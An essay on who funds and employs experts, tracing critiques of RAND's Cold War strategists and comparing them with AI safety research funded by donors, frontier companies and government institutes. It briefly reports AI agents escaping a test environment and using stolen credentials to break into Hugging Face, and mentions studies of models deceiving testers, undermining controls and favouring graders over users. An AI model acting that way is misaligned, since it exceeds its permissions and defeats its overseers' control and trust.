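Marcus Raskin, a former National Security Council staff member, made the bluntest attack on the strategists' employment. In November 1963 he wrote in The New York Review of Books that the main function of the defense institutes was "to justify and extend the existence of their employers". He said government agencies paid professors $50 to $100 a day as consultants, and missile companies paid as much as $300.

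In Raskin's account, the armed services had always wanted faster, stronger and more numerous weapons. In the late 1950s, some officials under President Eisenhower who wanted to limit spending began to ask why the country needed so many when a fairly small number would deter the Soviet Union. The services and their suppliers then needed a theory in which nuclear war could serve some political purpose. Henry Kissinger offered limited nuclear war, and Kahn and others offered controlled attacks on military targets. Raskin advised reading this literature as one reads a car advertisement, for what it reveals about the seller and the audience.

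This argument depends on a military client more than the critics' other arguments do, because it only works if someone wants the weapons and has to justify them to whoever approves the funding.

Raskin's evidence was his own reading of the work, while he was in government and afterwards. He cited no case of a general asking for a theory. His account also fits badly with Paxson's bomber study and Wohlstetter's bases study, which many officers disliked. But an analyst can annoy a client over particulars and still help it overall. Green, who thought the bases study was RAND's best major work, pointed out that Wohlstetter's later writing envisioned an immense deterrent with many purposes.

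Robert Levine, the RAND economist who wrote the book under review, thought it unfair to judge arguments by who made them. Raskin saw in this a common American reluctance to ask who had paid whom to say what. Levine's principle is sound when readers can check an argument for themselves, but much of RAND's work was secret, and outsiders could judge that work by little except the author's reputation and employer. Green asked whether classified work was a contribution to knowledge at all or, until somebody published it, "a fiction". Chomsky went further and denied that experts had any hidden theory or information that could put policy beyond an outsider's criticism. A secret count disproved the missile gap, which is awkward for Chomsky's claim and just as awkward for the experts who had believed in the gap. The same problem can arise wherever one body, military or not, controls what the analyst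 may see and repeat.

### A lawyer's independence

Green found his most telling evidence in a friendly book about RAND by the political scientist Bruce Smith. Smith quoted an internal Air Force study of about 1952, which described a "lawyer-client relationship" between RAND and the Air Force. According to the study, it was inappropriate for RAND to "represent" more than one of the armed services, because they competed for budgets and duties.

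RAND told its military client things it didn't want to hear, but Green observed that RAND had published nothing that questioned the premises of American Cold War policy. It had also sponsored none of the new histories that gave the United States a share of the blame for the conflict. Smith's answer, as Green reported it, was that RAND had succeeded because it avoided complete dependence on the Air Force. If some studies made unrealistic assumptions, Smith thought the remedy was better analysis by more professional advisers. The two accounts are compatible, because RAND's analysts could be independent about how to deter the Soviet Union while none of them published doubts about whether so much deterrence was necessary.

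This charge, of taking the sponsor's aims as given, requires a sponsor with aims. It doesn't require one with bombers.

Hiring could also explain the missing dissent. People who doubted the whole enterprise would seldom have applied to RAND, and might not have been hired if they had. Green worried that one could become an expert in this field only by adopting a particular political stance. Horowitz (2013), in *The War Game*, first published in 1963, called the strategists "new civilian militarists", a label that describes an outlook and could fit people without a military contract. Martin Oppenheimer also used the label in Dissent's *The Peace Research Game*, and accused the group of supplying the Establishment with scientific "armor". He included Kissinger and the physicist Edward Teller along with Kahn, so he evidently didn't mean only RAND's staff. Horowitz was also impatient with purely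 moral protest. He argued that people who objected to treating war as a game had to say what would happen if the opponent became the better player.

In 1963 Frank Collbohm asked Wohlstetter, RAND's best-known strategist, to resign, and fired him when he refused. Chalmers Johnson, a political scientist who had briefly consulted for RAND, told the story in a ZNetwork review of Alex Abella's history of RAND. Collbohm was loyal to the Air Force, and he held it against Wohlstetter that his ideas ran counter to the service's and that he had backed John F. Kennedy and Robert McNamara. Bernard Brodie, who had long resented Wohlstetter's influence, also stirred up Collbohm's anger. The Air Force's wishes were one cause among several, and Collbohm did not need an order from a general to act.

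Green experienced a milder form of selection himself. The editors of the journal *World Politics* split over whether to publish his 1968 essay. Richard Falk was in favour, while Klaus Knorr, whom Green had mocked four years earlier for praising Kahn's "masterly command of method", was against. The editors consulted four more readers, most of whom favoured publication, and printed the essay with a note inviting readers to judge for themselves.

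### The Viet Cong interviews

The critics' charges became more urgent during the Vietnam War because the client was fighting while the analysts worked. Chomsky (1969), in *The Menace of Liberal Scholarship*, named three things that corrupt scholars: access to money and power, an ideology that nearly everyone shares, and the professional's wish to use the techniques he has mastered. Of these, only access to money and power comes close to requiring a client. His main example from RAND was the economist Charles Wolf, who wanted counterinsurgency to focus more on people's behavior than on their attitudes. This approach could include "confiscation of chickens, razing of houses, or destruction of villages" if it changed what villagers did.

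Chomsky conceded that he couldn't judge how seriously the commanders took such work, and relied on former officials who thought they might take it seriously. Those officials appeared in a conference volume, and Richard Pfeffer complained in *An Exchange on Liberal Scholarship* (1969) that Chomsky had used it mostly as a foil for a broader argument. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND consultant to the Defense Department, did dissent in the volume, saying that American bombing had demolished Vietnamese society.

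RAND's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors are a better test of the client's influence, because RAND analysts drew opposite conclusions from them. Mai Elliott, who worked on the project in Saigon, wrote its history in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010). In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to know who the Viet Cong were and what motivated them, so RAND sent two political scientists, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, to Saigon. They asked prisoners and defectors why they had joined, how they lived and what they were fighting for. They described a disciplined and committed movement whose members saw themselves as continuing the struggle for independence from France. These findings were discouraging for officials deciding whether to enter the war in force.

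Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on Soviet civil defense, then took over the project, and its emphasis moved to the effects of American weapons, especially aircraft, on the enemy. He reported that bombing and shelling were wearing down Viet Cong morale and that villagers often blamed the guerrillas for drawing fire. Senior officers and Pentagon officials welcomed his briefings, but colleagues at RAND did not. Konrad Kellen, who studied the same interviews, concluded that the Viet Cong would not break, and RAND eventually replaced Gouré.

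The critics are partly right. The client was receptive to the answer that suited its plans, and the new questions suited a client that was dropping bombs. An interviewer who asks mainly about bombing will hear a lot about fear of bombing and less about why people keep fighting in spite of it. But the same client had paid for the discouraging first report, and Gouré's sharpest critics also worked for RAND. All of this could have happened even if Gouré was sincere. The interviews also had a weakness that a different sponsor would not have fixed, because prisoners and defectors are a poor sample of an army and have reasons to please whoever is holding them.

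Critics found other explanations for RAND's mistakes in Vietnam. Johnson thought its researchers underestimated the Viet Cong because they reduced human motives to self-interest, as economists do. In April 1967 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books blamed theories such as Schelling's "compellence", the use of measured pain to force an enemy to do something. The reviewer suspected that the neat steps of escalation in these theories led American leaders to believe they could enter the war without much risk of fighting the Soviet Union or China. If so, Schelling did harm through his readers, and an official could have picked up the idea from a bookshop.

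In October 1969 Kellen, Ellsberg and four other RAND analysts publicly called for the United States to leave Vietnam within a year. They could do that openly because it was an opinion, but the evidence was classified. In 1971 Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the war to Congress and the press, and RAND's president, Harry Rowen, lost his job over the scandal.

### Whether military money bent research or enlarged it

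Historians later asked the critics' question about American science as a whole. In an article on quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, Paul Forman argued that military money had changed the content of physics between 1940 and 1960 as well as its institutions. Stuart Leslie extended the argument to MIT and Stanford in a 1993 book. According to Hounshell, two reviewers, Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger, agreed that military contracts had made both universities grow fast but denied that Leslie had shown research leaving its "true" or "natural" path. They thought the money had generously supplemented work that was already under way.

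The dispute depends on what physicists would have done without the contracts, which nobody can observe. Kevles and Geiger have the stronger argument about the word "distortion", since it assumes a course that science would have taken without a funder, and science always has one. But enlarging one line of work can also change a field. If it grows tenfold and its neighbors don't, students go where the jobs are, even if somebody would have proposed each project anyway. The economist Seymour Melman made a related argument about industry, that defense spending crowded out civilian research and drew manufacturers away from competitive markets. His opponents credit the same spending with America's technological lead.

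RAND supplies examples for both sides. Richard Bellman's mathematics, which had many civilian uses, looks like enlargement, but Wohlstetter would hardly have moved from logic to bomber bases without the Air Force. Forman's thesis also makes it harder to clear researchers by showing that they have no client. Many of the physicists he had in mind had military funding without military orders, so if he was right, a funder can change what a field knows without setting any of its questions.

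### Arms controllers with weapons contracts

Critics in the 1960s mostly targeted people who wanted more weapons or better plans for using them. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, instead examines scientists who wanted fewer weapons. His book *Strange Stability* concerns what he calls the doctrine of "development without deployment", under which an expert could oppose fielding a weapon while research on it continued. According to an essay on the book by the technology-policy researcher Matias (2026), Wilson argues that experts gained money and influence by advising the government, campaigning publicly for arms control and working privately for weapons makers.

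Wilson's most striking case is the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who published a famous article against missile defense in *Scientific American* in 1968. By his account, the first draft they submitted supported missile defense, and the magazine's editors coaxed them towards opposing it. Later scientists took the pair as a model of the independent expert who speaks out, without knowing that both had contracts with weapons makers when the article appeared.

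The contracts show that a public stand against a weapon is weak evidence that a scientist has no military ties. A scientist who opposed deployment also gave up less than it seemed, since the research contracts could continue. The contracts don't show that the article was wrong or that its authors didn't believe it.

Matias thinks insiders could define "stability" to suit themselves, and suspects that "safety" and "alignment" may be used the same way in arguments about AI. Matias supports the call for independent evaluators of AI, but concedes that it is also an argument about who should get paid.

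Matias also cites a naval officer who argued in a review of the book that because nuclear weapons are hardly ever used, the people in charge of them have to rely on experts' forecasts. This helps explain how the strategists became so influential. Coastal Command could test Blackett's advice by resetting its depth charges and counting damaged submarines, but the Air Force had no such way to test RAND's.

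## Who has paid and employed AI safety researchers, 2000 to 2026

Alignment research began without a military patron like RAND's General Arnold. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger of machines improving themselves beyond human control, founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say that his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped draw them into the field. A few established academics, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, later brought the subject to a wider audience. But David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe".

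Unlike RAND's founders, who had a customer before they hired staff, alignment researchers started with a question and then had to find someone to fund work on it. US federal agencies had little interest in the subject, so most organisations turned to private donors who were worried about advanced AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to put money where it will do the most good.

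The best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has granted more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The recipients include nonprofits, universities and individuals, and the category probably covers more than safety research.

In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. That would fund Wallsten's proposed RAND for AI for almost six years. But commitments can cover several years of work, so they are a poor guide to annual spending. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

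Donors can steer a research field without commissioning any work. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, has recently attracted a surge of researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and to grantmakers associated with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, wrote more playfully in 2024, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If Hendrycks is right, philanthropy has made one line of alignment research grow faster than others, as Forman thought military money did in physics. The donors did this without secrets or armed forces, and they are funders rather than clients.

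### Defense money in the universities

Computer science departments also received money from the US Department of Defense, which was arguably the first major investor in AI and in 2024 requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the Defense Department's calls for grant applications. They started with 46,175 calls from a government database, kept those from the Defense Department, and ended up with 7,187 documents dated 2007 to 2023. They searched these by keyword, grouped calls that were reissued from year to year, and read a selection closely.

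They call what they found "mutual enlistment", in which the department borrows whatever methods are fashionable in academic research and academics learn to describe their work in terms of military needs. For instance, the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asked for "blue sky" research with no particular application in mind, but required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. It also aimed to train students "for the defense workforce".

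In many calls, the department praises a technique, points out that it doesn't yet work under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" caveat. For deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, the problem was often unreliability, which also concerns safety researchers. A 2018 call cited the method's "crippling fragility", and several calls forbade applicants to use it. By 2020 the department had changed its mind and was seeking work on "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning", though it conceded that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat deep learning.

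DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, issued two later calls. Learning Introspective Control, announced in August 2021, was for machine learning that would let ground vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events their designers had not predicted. Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, from May 2022, was about whether people could trust autonomous systems used in surveillance, logistics, planning and command. Its expected benefits included a faster pace of operations. DARPA had asked for something like interpretability as early as 2010, when it sought a battlefield camera, under its Mind's Eye programme, that could explain its reasoning by showing the relevant stretches of video.

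A solicitation shows what an agency hoped to buy, but not who took the money or what they did with it. Many academics did take defense money, though. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department. Sireesh Gururaja, one of the study's three authors, thanks the military for partly supporting his own work, though not the study itself. The study is weaker on motives. Gururaja and his co-authors argue that the label "basic research" gives academics a way to avoid thinking about war. This is plausible, but a funding call isn't evidence of what its readers think.

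Some military money has therefore gone into making AI reliable. Someone who made drone swarms steadier under a DARPA grant would have a military funder that chose the general problem and belonged to a department with armed forces. That arrangement is closer to RAND's than any at Yudkowsky's institute. Researchers who fit the narrower definition of AI safety have got their money mainly from donors and, increasingly, from companies.

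### On the company payroll

In the early 2010s, people who wanted to build highly intelligent machines for everyone's benefit began to find jobs at companies such as DeepMind, now part of Google. These companies offered more computing power, research time and prestige than a university could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side. Around 2022 the companies began to sell products in earnest and tightened control over what staff could publish.

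By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Many researchers concluded that they had to work in industry to study the best systems. But access varies within companies too, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Industry does pay more. The average computer science doctoral student gets about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

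When a researcher at such a company studies whether models deceive their testers, the company pays for the work, which settles the first of the five tests. The company also has the final say on research questions, and it can influence them without rejecting any. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Their comments were mostly about appearances. He said people who expected a refusal wondered why they should put time into a project at all. His account is anonymous, but Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, gave Fortune (2024) a similar one under his own name. He described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of artificial general intelligence, and the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff.

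The company also controls secret information such as the unreleased models, the training data and the records of what the models did in testing. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke publicly about risks. According to SCMP's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies.

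The fourth question is who acts on the answers in military operations, and here the comparison with RAND fails. A company that learns its model deceives testers can delay the release, retrain the model, add safeguards, or release it anyway. These are product decisions, and the company commands no military forces.

The fifth question is about punishment. A researcher who falls out with one company can often go to another. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", went to Anthropic, as did the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. Another cofounder, Ilya Sutskever, started his own company. Being able to move to a rival makes dismissal less frightening, but it doesn't help much if a researcher thinks none of these companies should be building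 their AI systems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. His colleague Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

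On October 1 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed both men and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. The company gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

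The three gave a different account in a four-page letter on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

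The three denied being the source of a leak to *The Information*, which had published an article on September 1 about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

The two accounts conflict mainly over motive. Korbak thought he was doing his job, but OpenAI could sincerely regard the same conduct as a breach of trust, since a contact person for outside investigators has to decide every day how much to tell them. Outsiders can't judge whether he decided badly, because OpenAI has not published the specifics and Korbak is reporting a conversation. On either account, a frontier company can dismiss safety staff quickly without explaining itself in public, and neither account mentions a military customer.

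Frank Collbohm's dismissal of Albert Wohlstetter in 1963 is a fair comparison. There too, an employer removed a well-known analyst amid a dispute about loyalty, and outsiders had to piece together the reasons. But Collbohm was protecting RAND's relationship with an armed service, while the three former OpenAI employees accuse the company of protecting itself.

In the letter they also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. It signed a new agreement with METR in November, though some critics found its terms disappointing.

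### Assessors inside the companies

The new agreements followed a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. He cited the precedent of regulators who sometimes station supervisors inside large banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

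Anthropic gave the team's six members laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools its own risk assessors use, and encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It gave up any right to block METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

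Sam Altman had promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also offer employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, describes how they divided the work. METR would look for abnormal behavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. Apollo would investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire would monitor training through signals inside the models, and Transluce would check whether OpenAI's own safety tests catch deception and manipulation.

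These arrangements are limited in time as well as scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. People who handle sensitive material must use OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information. A safety committee of OpenAI's board sees the full reports. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

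NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but he was pleased with the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. That is also a weakness, because a company that voluntarily admits assessors for six weeks can refuse to extend their stay, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

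Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. He argued that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, too few staff, and too many friends at the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

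METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports when Gyges wrote. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report. It issued an original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

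Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20 and called it "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and they began before the company announced the new arrangement.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review. It made no redactions, and the review's conclusions did not change after the company commented. But this doesn't show what assessors with much more access will be able to publish, and METR expected different terms to govern its later work.

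On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used extensive private data from Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reported that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is believable, since whatever speeds up research at one company would interest its rivals. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories.

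METR could at least say what kinds of evidence were missing, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Any friendships between the two staffs didn't stop METR from publishing this unwelcome judgment.

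An embedded assessor's position differs from both a RAND analyst's and an employee's. The Air Force gave RAND both money and access to secrets, whereas METR gets its money and its access from different places. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold. But METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR has $71 million from other sources and can afford to lose a customer, but it still depends on developers for access to the models it assesses.

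### What a commercial employer has in common with the Air Force

Several of the charges from the 1960s apply almost unchanged to AI companies. Raskin accused the defense institutes of finding reasons for weapons that their employers already wanted. Transformer makes a similar complaint about AI companies and calls the practice "safety-washing". Company leaders warn that their models could be catastrophic, then say they must build them quickly because someone less careful will otherwise get there first. Safety research makes this argument more convincing, whatever the researchers intended. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the bar for claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides.

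As with Raskin, most of the evidence comes from interpreting public statements, and some cases don't fit the argument easily. For example, Apollo and OpenAI jointly published work showing that, as a certain kind of training continues, models can increasingly favor whatever pleases their grader over what users ask for. OpenAI is unlikely to have sought that result for public relations. But a company can still benefit from a reputation for publishing embarrassing findings about its models, much as the Air Force benefited from RAND's independence while disliking particular studies.

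Green's complaint that RAND never questioned its sponsor's aims also applies to AI safety researchers, though less completely. A safety researcher can tell a company that its tests are poor and its monitoring has gaps, but someone who believes that nobody should build the next model is less likely to apply for the job and may not stay long. Unlike RAND in the 1950s, the field has donors who support work outside the companies, and people have left those companies and criticised them by name. Even Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower progress, although ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

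Of the charges, the one about secrecy still applies most fully when the client is a company. Ellsberg's former adviser couldn't dispute the missile gap because he wasn't allowed to see the evidence. Readers of METR's November assessment are better off because they know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they still can't check whether it supports the conclusion. The problem arises from control over information, whether about Soviet missiles or training methods.

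AI safety research would have other faults even if every researcher worked for a university. A paper cited in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The paper raises the concern that a small community of people who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behavior. Like Blackett's objections to the nuclear strategists, this is a criticism of how people reason from thin evidence, and answering it requires better experiments.

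One complaint about RAND is that its analysts made the Air Force's plans for nuclear war more workable. That complaint does not apply to safety researchers employed by a company, because a company has no war plans. Their ordinary work also differs from RAND's Viet Cong interviews, in which the questions came to suit a client that was already dropping bombs. Any effect a model tester's findings have on a military operation comes through a customer with its own forces, and the tester may never learn what that customer did with them.

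## Government AI safety institutes and their turn to security, 2023 to 2026

Governments, unlike companies, have armed forces, so their AI safety institutes are obvious places to look for a military client like the one RAND had in the Air Force. Since 2023 the British and American governments have employed AI safety researchers in civilian bodies that test advanced models. Both bodies formed ties with intelligence and defense agencies early on, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names.

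### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. According to UKTN (2023), the tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth chaired it, and its job was to advise on models whose abilities could threaten public safety and global security. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, which argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for such models, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

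The same report announced an advisory board that mixed AI researchers with security officials. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a trade association's summary, lists Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, along with the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. GCHQ mostly gathers intelligence, but it also helps the Ministry of Defence run the National Cyber Force, which attacks adversaries' computer networks. An agency that conducts operations could therefore give advice from the beginning, but a seat on an advisory board carries no power to order a test.

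The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its stated remit ranged from social harms to the complete loss of human control over AI. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that the institute had hired 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield joined as research directors. Summerfield was to lead work on AI's effects on society.

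In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in a new government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the body would be renamed again, this time as the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described as a partnership with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) reported that the institute would assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. eWeek also lists the National Cyber Security Centre,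 part of GCHQ, as a partner. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

Hogarth said in a statement reprinted by Times of AI that the focus "from the start has been on security". The membership of his first advisory board supports this, but the institute's original remit and Summerfield's appointment show that security was one interest among several.

The institute continued to research AI systems that might escape control after its name changed. In a written statement to Parliament (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government warned that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that began with about £15 million. According to techUK, the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of evaluations to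 describe how quickly models were improving at hacking, laboratory science and working without supervision, and how well companies' safeguards held up. The report gave aggregated results, so readers could see the trends but not how each model had performed.

### An American institute with three names

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that is better known for measurement standards. The institute could not require companies to hand over models, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 to let it test major models before release.

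Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk), but still made national security the centre's main subject. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. The centre stayed at NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing (NIST, 2025).

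Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MacKenzie that the core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Carson was more accurate about the tests, since the old institute had also examined cyber and biological risks, but Carvao was more persuasive about the purpose, because evaluating "adversaries' AI" makes rivalry between states part of the mission.

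Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By November the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The US centre was in poor shape by then. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). General Arnold gave RAND $10 million in 1946, when a dollar bought far more. The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

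Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. A White House office is still far removed from an operational military unit such as a bomber squadron, but it is much closer to one than a standards laboratory is.

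### The 2024 memorandum, TRAINS and nuclear questions

The American institute had links to the security agencies before any of the renamings. On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided AI testing among government agencies. The institute became the main contact for companies willing to submit models for testing before or after release. It was also to check whether those models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. The memorandum gave classified testing for cyber threats to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, and for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department.

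The institute also had to report its findings to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser. Under the same memorandum, military and intelligence agencies had to make more use of the most capable models. Testing and adoption were part of the same policy, though different people carried them out.

A month later the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the members as experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and run joint tests in several fields, including conventional military capabilities. TRAINS survived the change of government and was still growing under CAISI as of May 2026.

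The taskforce resembles early RAND in that civilian researchers and military officials work together on problems that require secret knowledge. But a civilian agency leads it, and its stated purpose is to find out what AI models might let other people do, whereas RAND advised the Air Force on what the Air Force itself should do.

The nuclear work shows why safety researchers want access to secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains American warheads, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to find out whether its Claude models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's staff can't judge this well on their own, because a convincing answer about bomb design may be wrong and the people who would know mostly can't talk about it.

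The agency's experts therefore tested the models themselves and helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. It is meant to let through a student's question about how a reactor works but not an attempt to design a warhead. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had been right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests and that the company had begun using it on real conversations.

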